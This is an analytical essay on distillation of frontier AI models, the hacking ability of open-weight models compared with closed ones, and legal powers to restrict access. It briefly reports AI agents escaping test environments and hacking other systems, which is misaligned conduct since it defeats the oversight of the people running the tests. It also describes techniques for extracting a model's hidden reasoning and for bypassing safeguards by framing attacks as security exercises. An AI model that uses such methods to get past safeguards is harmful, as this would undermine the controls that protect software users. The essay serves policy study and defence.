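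Lambert's account seems closer to the truth than the agencies'. Alibaba probably wouldn't have gone to so much trouble for useless data, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model learned from them. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies come so close to American ones with far less computing power. Anthropic has an interest in a larger estimate of distillation's effect, because it supports US controls on chip exports and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

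### Countermeasures

Anthropic uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract training data. It also compares account details to find accounts that belong to the same organisation, and can then ban them all at once. If an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic may demand proof of identity.

Anthropic also tries to make Claude's answers less useful for training a student model. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning instead of all of it. Some companies found ways to make Claude restate the hidden reasoning. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and scaled up the few that worked. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its developer interface from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a common way to extract reasoning.

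The three agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil a training set without alerting its owner. But like Fable's hidden limit on AI development, it could mislead innocent customers, and the agencies report that distillers run quality checks to detect such defences. Their recommendation that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share information has fewer drawbacks. It could help them detect a company that spreads its requests over several providers, which any one provider would struggle to notice alone.

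The figures suggest that these measures have not reduced the volume. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June complaint about Alibaba fell within the May-to-July period, more than 120 million came after 5 June. The daily average would then have more than tripled, from about 640,000 to about 2.2 million. But Anthropic may have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, so the real increase could be smaller. Uren concludes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) that the United States will not win this contest, and nothing in Anthropic's September report contradicts him.

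Protecting one narrow ability may be easier than protecting the whole model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems. Fable's safeguards degraded the results so much that Z.ai gave up. This is the best evidence so far that blocking a subject also keeps it out of a distiller's training data. But Z.ai's staff then switched to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, because they judged both models' safeguards weaker.

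### Kimi K3's hacking ability

If a company trained a student model on the answers of a teacher model that refused only hacking questions, testers could measure how much hacking ability the student acquired anyway. Kimi K3 might be a natural experiment of this kind. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, it performed within three points of Claude Fable 5 overall but was much further behind in hacking.

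The British and American government testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and records how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The final stage is *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

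| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the score for the US models and GLM-5.2's score of zero. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

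K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models managed six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. One success still shows that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

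### Explanations for the gap

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about programming, general knowledge and tasks for AI agents. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so few hacking answers would have reached the training data. K3 could therefore come close to Claude in general ability without matching it in hacking. The exploit results fit this explanation, because K3 made some progress on the early stages but never reached the last one, where blocking should matter most.

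The last stage is also the hardest, though, so any weaker model would tend to fail there, and GLM-5.2 also did. The Decoder itself notes that K3's results fit the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models trail in hacking. If K3 performs about as well as expected for an open model, blocked answers may explain little of its shortfall.

Another difficulty is that nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3 learned from. If most of the answers came from Opus models, as Anthropic's report suggests, Fable's stricter hacking safeguards would have made little difference. K3 would have learned from models weaker at hacking than Fable, so it would show the same gap even if they had answered every question.

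Moonshot may also have had less computing power. Just Security cites an estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. A shortage would probably hold K3 back in everything, but it might affect hacking more if hacking skill requires a lot of reinforcement learning on long tasks. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips despite US export controls, which would weaken this explanation if true.

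Even without any shortage, the same result could occur if Moonshot spent less effort training K3 on exploits than on the programming and office work its customers pay for. Z.ai had to build special hacking challenges for GLM-5.3, which suggests that a strong programming model does not reach its full hacking ability without training on hacking tasks.

The tests may also have understated K3's abilities. Because of how K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their usual tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. K3 might have scored higher with better tools or more computing time. But closing a gap of zero to 20 full exploits would probably take a large improvement, so weak testing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The general comparison could instead overstate K3's ability, if K3 does well on familiar tests but falls further behind Fable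 on unfamiliar work.

K3 is therefore weak evidence that blocking answers keeps a hazard from passing to a student model. Its results could mean that blocking worked, or that K3 was some months behind and its makers had concentrated on other things.

### From general reasoning to hacking

A student model may learn most of what it needs for hacking without ever seeing a hacking answer. Anthropic reports that in its research, models distilled from a frontier model could help people achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the answers collected from that model contained little about either. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on almost every task. Anthropic did not publish the size of the effect or describe the experiments. Its conclusion is plausible for hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

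A company can build on that general skill without a teacher model. Public databases contain thousands of known flaws, and a computer can check whether an exploit works, so the company can train a model by rewarding each success. Z.ai used public data on flaws to create its challenges, then collected another American model's solutions and had Opus 4.6 grade them. If Anthropic's account is right, at least some of the hacking abilities that Z.ai called "emergent" when it announced GLM-5.3 came from deliberate work.

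This kind of practice is less suited to biology, because a computer cannot reliably check whether a change to a virus would work and laboratory experiments are slow. Detailed knowledge also matters more in biology, though a student could get some of it from published papers. Blocking a teacher's answers about pathogens probably delays a distiller longer than blocking its answers about exploits, but Anthropic's finding suggests the protection is incomplete.

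A controlled experiment could measure the delay much better than K3 does. Researchers could train two identical students on the same teacher's answers, leaving out the hacking answers for one, and then give both the same additional training on public flaws. If the student without the hacking answers caught up after a few days of training, classifiers on the teacher would add very little delay. If it needed months, a developer could rely on the classifiers for at least part of the time software owners need to make repairs.

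## Competing models with open weights

A rival may be able to match a restricted model by training its own, without stealing or distilling the original. If it publishes the weights, attackers can download them, and the restrictions on the original affect only people who follow the rules. This is the *futility objection* to access controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes part of it in *Import AI 465*. He writes that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies that can block requests and check customers, and that publishing a model like Kimi K3 takes this control away.

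The objection is right only once an equally capable model is available to download. Step 4 of the argument for resuming therefore depends heavily on how long open models lag behind closed ones, and on what defenders can do in that time.

### AISI's measurement of the lag

In its July 2026 study, AISI matched each open model to the closed model it most resembled and counted the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws, attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

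GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind in AISI's internal tests.

The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack that testers also used for Kimi K3. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a leading model for hacking. The range of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open model, and DeepSeek was further behind on long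 attacks.

Lower prices partly make up for the weaker ability of open-weight models. AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models solved every time. In the same comparison for another pair, at advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 45 times for the cost of one task with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts could help a lot with a task the cheaper model manages occasionally, though not with one it can never do.

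AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task result because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The study covers only hacking.

The lag also describes an open model at its release, when the gap is narrowest, because closed models keep improving until the next open release. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that by the time AISI published, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the network attack.

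AISI's most important caveat is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether later open models will repeat those jumps.

### CAISI's assessment and the gap in biology

CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2. It found that the model's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

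CAISI combined its tests using *item response theory*, a method developed for human exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 400 points ahead should solve about 91% of them. The method can compare many models on one scale, but it treats hacking as a single skill. A model that writes exploits very well but runs long operations poorly would get a middling score that doesn't reflect either ability.

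GLM-5.2 scored well below Mythos Preview on the separate tests. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for known browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, they scored 39.3% and 65.6%. So when the US government suspended Anthropic's models in June, the objection that this was futile was wrong about building exploits. It was right about the minor flaws Amazon had found, because an open model could already find those too.

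Neither study measured a lag in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct, so the finding is evidence of weaker safeguards rather than greater ability. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for Mythos Preview. These gaps are much smaller than the ones in hacking, but solving olympiad problems is very different from designing a pathogen.

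In OpenAI's 2025 study, a retrained version of gpt-oss came close to the closed model o3 in biology less than four months after o3 came out. The lag in biological knowledge may therefore be no longer than the lag in hacking, though a single comparison between two models from the same company is weak evidence.

Even if the lags were equal, a few months would help defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to its users. Developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment takes much longer, and many of these preparations cannot begin until someone knows which pathogen to prepare for.

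### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one of equal capability would arrive between early August and early November 2026. With the older lag of six to ten months, it would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It delayed the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That put the open release less than five months after Mythos Preview. ExploitBench gives the most direct comparison:

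| Model | Release in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (closed) | April | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4% | Z.ai |

Z.ai's score comes from *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), which also reports that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about vulnerabilities. A developer's own results deserve some suspicion, but the 2.8-point gap to Mythos Preview is about as large as the difference between two government measurements of GLM-5.2 (21.4% and 24%).

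Other testers broadly support Z.ai's claims. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" with open weights. Abdullahi describes the result a little more cautiously in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026).

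GLM-5.3 appears weaker in longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models were ahead. A newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*, while Kimi K3 completed it in one in ten.

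The lag on long attacks may also be shrinking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that every publicly tested model scored zero on its long scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open model to do so, a few months later. Irregular thinks open models now lack reliability over long operations more than they lack basic knowledge of hacking.

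*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, combines several tests and places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so those closed models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Together, all these results suggest that by the end of August GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but probably did not match it at carrying out a whole attack.

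Benchmarks could still mislead in either direction. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the gap with one fixed set of tests, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era of models. Developers can also train for public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 illustrate this risk. The model was within two points of Mythos Preview on a public set of science questions, but scored about half as high on a programming test that CAISI keeps private.

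A stronger open model may already have followed. On 24 October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks while keeping general programming skills. But Ament, Edelman and Barry thought early results showed that the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at developing exploits (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). If they are right, Moonshot has had difficulty separating hacking from ordinary programming.

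### What the lag is worth to defenders

Defenders had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Only Anthropic's first partners had all of that time, because others joined later. The European cybersecurity agency ENISA lost at least 18 days of access when the US government halted exports of the models in June. A halt that cuts off defenders leaves them less time to use the models before competing weights are released.

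The value of the lag also depends on how quickly people repair software. Suppose that software owners fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month and that no new ones appear. If the share is *r* and the lag is *L* months, the part still unfixed when an open equal arrives is (1 − *r*)^*L*:

| Share fixed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
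| 5% | 81% | 70% | 60% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| 40% | 13% | 3% | 1% |

The rates are invented, but they show that the repair rate matters as well as the length of the lag. At the slowest rate, 5%, extending the lag from four months to ten reduces the unfixed share from 81% to 60%. Raising the rate to 20% reduces the share further, even with a four-month lag.

In 2026, repairing software flaws was much slower than finding them. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers,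 which means about 4% were fixed.

The situation may have been somewhat better than the ledger showed. Maintainers may have fixed flaws that were not yet marked as fixed, and they may have started with the most dangerous ones. Some reports were also recent. But even a fix rate several times higher would have left most of the known flaws open when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before the fixed version reaches users. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 these public fixes and asked it to attack the current version of the browser. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

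Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. Setting up the experiment cost much more, bringing the total to over $100,000. Attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

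Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship and delivering them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but a week is longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Giving defenders early access to a strong model is therefore not enough if they keep distributing repairs the same way. Many organisations are slower than browser makers. A hospital, for example, may need to test an update on its medical equipment before installing it.

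So far, open models seem to have done less damage than some people feared. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold "by all measures" with little visible effect. Lambert thought an accidental release of Mythos would have sped up the growth in attacks rather than transformed it.

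A series of critical flaws was then disclosed in late October, which people called "Black October", and incident responders were reportedly under strain. Lambert became more nervous but largely kept to the original argument, pointing out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, someone using the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a page that contains it.

Two months without a collapse of public infrastructure is decent evidence against the most extreme predictions, but weaker evidence that the weights were safe to publish. Attackers need time to build around a new tool, victims may not know they have been hacked, and GLM-5.3 seems less capable than Mythos Preview over a long operation. The disclosures are also hard to interpret, because defenders using the same models would produce a surge in known flaws too.

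### Competing views of restriction

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. This can justify restricting a model only if the right defenders get access early and can deliver repairs before the lag ends. In 2026, some large organisations got early access, but defenders mostly could not deliver repairs in time. This is as much a reason to speed up repairs as to doubt restriction, since publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have given defenders no head start.

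Critics of restriction argue that it mainly burdens law-abiding users. They are right if attackers can easily switch to an open model while honest users lose access they cannot replace. Switching has become easier. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they presented their attack as a security exercise. An honest company could download the same model, but its customers or its own rules might forbid Chinese software.

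This criticism has therefore become much more convincing for exploit-writing at the level of Mythos Preview, but it does not yet apply to abilities that newer closed models have and GLM-5.3 lacks. A restriction should loosen only as open models catch up with the particular ability it covers. Anthropic changed its limits in roughly this way on 1 September, when it allowed Fable to search for flaws. The change came within days of GLM-5.3's planned open release, though the two may not have been connected.

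A third view is that open models should face the same capability thresholds as closed ones. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading hacking skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI earns its money from closed models and would benefit from limits on open rivals, but the reasoning is sound, because if a threshold applies only to closed models, companies that release open ones can still supply the dangerous ability.

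Equal thresholds would work only if testers could measure the danger before publication and developers in every leading country complied. There are signs of willingness in China, where the government has drafted export rules for some AI hacking tools. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, though that is short compared with the 20 weeks defenders had already had. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That would prevent an open model from taking the lead, but would allow one to match any existing closed model, including one whose developer restricts it because it is dangerous.

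Others think openness helps defence. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai also launched a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

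Open-weight models do help people whom access controls leave out, such as a foreign electricity company waiting for approval or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. But for openness to help defenders more than attackers overall, defenders would have to repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. A model that only finds more flaws adds to the backlog of unrepaired ones, while a model that also writes and tests reliable repairs could reduce it. Users would still need to install those repairs before attackers could study them to build an exploit.

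## Who enforces the controls

Apart from the government's order in June, Anthropic has mostly chosen the restrictions on Fable and Mythos itself, and it can relax them. It did so in September, after its data-retention rule caused difficulties for business customers. A developer profits from access, so it will be most tempted to weaken a control that costs it a lot of sales. Unless someone else can insist on the controls, step 3 of the argument for resuming depends on the developer's goodwill.

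### What a licence would contain

A government that lets a halted model return could issue a licence with conditions. For a model like Mythos, these might state which data centres may hold the weights, which subjects the classifiers must block, what evidence customers must provide, and how long the logs must be kept. The conditions would have to be specific and achievable, unlike the unbreakable safeguards that officials reportedly wanted in June.

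Outside testers would check the safeguards before the model returned and again whenever the developer changed them. Anthropic made several such changes in 2026. The licence could require that breaking a safeguard cost the testers at least a set amount, a measure similar to the one FAR.AI used to compare leading models. This is more realistic than requiring unbreakable safeguards, and the government could raise the amount as attackers improve.

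*Global Shell Games* tested company-formation firms by applying under false pretences, and inspectors could test a developer's customer verification the same way. If the developer wrongly approved 5% of unsuitable applicants, the chance of it rejecting 60 independent fake applications in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 5%, so 60 straight rejections would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 straight rejections. Fake applications would not show how often the developer approves genuine professionals with bad motives.

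An inspector should first check that the logs are complete. Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' platforms for months. An inspector who read only the alerts during that time would have seen nothing wrong, but one who compared the total number of messages with the number the classifiers had checked would have found the problem.

The developer would also have to report incidents by a deadline, including control failures that caused no known harm. Companies would have little reason to report a failure if the penalty were as large as the penalty for hiding it. Fines also have to be large enough to make up for the breaches nobody discovers. A fine *F* deters a breach worth *G* to the company only if *pF* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in five, a $100 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $20 million.

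Withdrawing the model is the strongest sanction, but it also punishes honest customers, as the June suspension did. Regulators would also need smaller steps, such as stopping new approvals or suspending only the least restricted version. The licence should state in advance what the developer must do before it can offer the model again.

### Voluntary review in the United States

No federal licence of this kind exists. Ten days before the government suspended Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use these tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the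 model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The order therefore cannot compel any of the four access controls. The closest it comes to customer verification is the joint choice of early partners, which happens only if the developer agrees. The tests also cover only hacking, so being able to help design a pathogen would not make a model a covered model.

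Officials may be able to get more by asking than the order allows them to demand. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request two weeks after Anthropic lost both its models, and any company in that position might have feared a similar order. But restrictions based on such pressure last only while officials stay interested, and outsiders cannot check the terms.

The agencies finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

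Later that month, leading AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and review by a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The internal controls are mainly meant to monitor a model's abilities and alignment and to stop it from hacking other systems. They may help with dangers from the model itself, but they don't clearly cover who may use it.

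In December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The audits could still be useful if the companies publish them and let the auditors examine customer approvals and logs.

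### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export-control law gives the US government significant power, although Congress did not write it for chatbots. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

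The law fits model weights best. Sending controlled weights abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. Under the *deemed-export* rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa receives a copy of controlled weights in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule would not apply if the engineer were a permanent resident of the United States.

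Using a hosted model is different because the customer sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights. Calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch," according to Harvard Law Review. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

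The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. That argument is stronger against a company collecting millions of answers than against a foreign student asking for help with an essay. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests treating certain answers as controlled technology instead. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify if they were necessary to develop something the export rules already cover. But this theory would justify a domain limit on those answers more easily than a ban on all foreign access, and the June letter named the models rather than any category of answer.

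The letter also applied to foreign nationals from every country, although it relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the episode did little to settle the law.

If hosted use counts as an export, the developer's customers would also have to check their employees' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees might reach a controlled model through a sales platform or coding tool that sends requests to it. An American company would have to find every such connection, including any that switch to the newest model automatically.

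Congress could resolve the question. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. The test would be whether using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

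After the June order, the think tank IAPS compared the House bill with a narrower Senate version. Its paper, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, concludes that the House bill appears to cover online software, which could give the department clear authority over access to AI models. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only for users connected to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. A rule limited to those users would be much easier to defend than the June order. It would exempt the Brazilian student in Boston, for example, though developers would still need to know where their customers came from.

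In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration created a US control specifically on certain closed model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the control, and formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The November rule did not replace that control with a similar one for models. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), describes it as a rule about remote access to chips and servers. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule could hinder a company training a rival model, but someone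 with stolen or published weights can run a copy on far fewer chips.

Export law can therefore help keep closed weights inside the United States. If courts or Congress accept that hosted use is an export, the law can also force a developer to check users' nationality, and the department could attach domain limits and monitoring to a licence. None of this would restrict a dangerous American customer. Export law also does little to prevent open release, because it exempts software that is already widely available.

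### Powers in Europe and China

The European Union has the most complete set of legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

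The Act does not explicitly list the four access controls. But if the Commission found that a model's hacking ability posed a systemic risk, it could plausibly demand any of them to reduce that risk, and keep the model off the market if the developer refused. It could use the same power against an open-weight model, though only a ban before release would do much to reduce the risk.

It is still unclear how well these powers work in practice. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission can control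 a model's return to the market but not how the developer uses it internally beforehand. The fines also have limits. If the chance of detection is one in five, the maximum fine of 3% of a company's turnover deters only breaches worth less than 0.6% of turnover.

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's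 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The draft could therefore give the Chinese government some control over whether weights leave the country. It would not require domain limits, customer verification or monitoring for foreigners who use a Chinese model online. The exemption also means the draft comes too late to restrict GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. If the final rules require a licence for new open releases, officials could block the next one, but a simplified procedure suggests they intend to approve most releases. The commerce ministry has said that preventing misuse is one aim and that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

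| | Closed weights | Domain limits | Customer verification | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | No | No | Only by agreement, for early partners | No |
| US export law | Partly: foreign transfers of weights that are still closed | Possibly, as a licence condition | By nationality or location, if hosted use is an export | Possibly, as a licence condition |
| EU AI Act | Probably, for models on the EU market | Probably, to reduce systemic risk | Probably, to reduce systemic risk | Probably, with a firm duty to report serious incidents |
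| China's draft controls | Partly: overseas deployment and perhaps new open releases | No | No | No |

### Objections to giving governments this power

Officials with the power to withdraw a model may use it arbitrarily. Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless", and the secret review framework has the same fault, since developers cannot plan for a threshold they have never seen. Some secrecy is reasonable because developers could train their models to pass a published test. But a government can keep the test questions secret and still publish a description of the threshold, the name of the official who decides, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. OpenAI, for example, has publicly defined "Critical" hacking ability without giving away the tests.

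Days before Anthropic received the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a power of this kind, which would let the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism. Anthropic has some commercial interest in the idea, because it can afford licensing more easily than a new competitor can. But a power with rules attached would be better than the one the government used.

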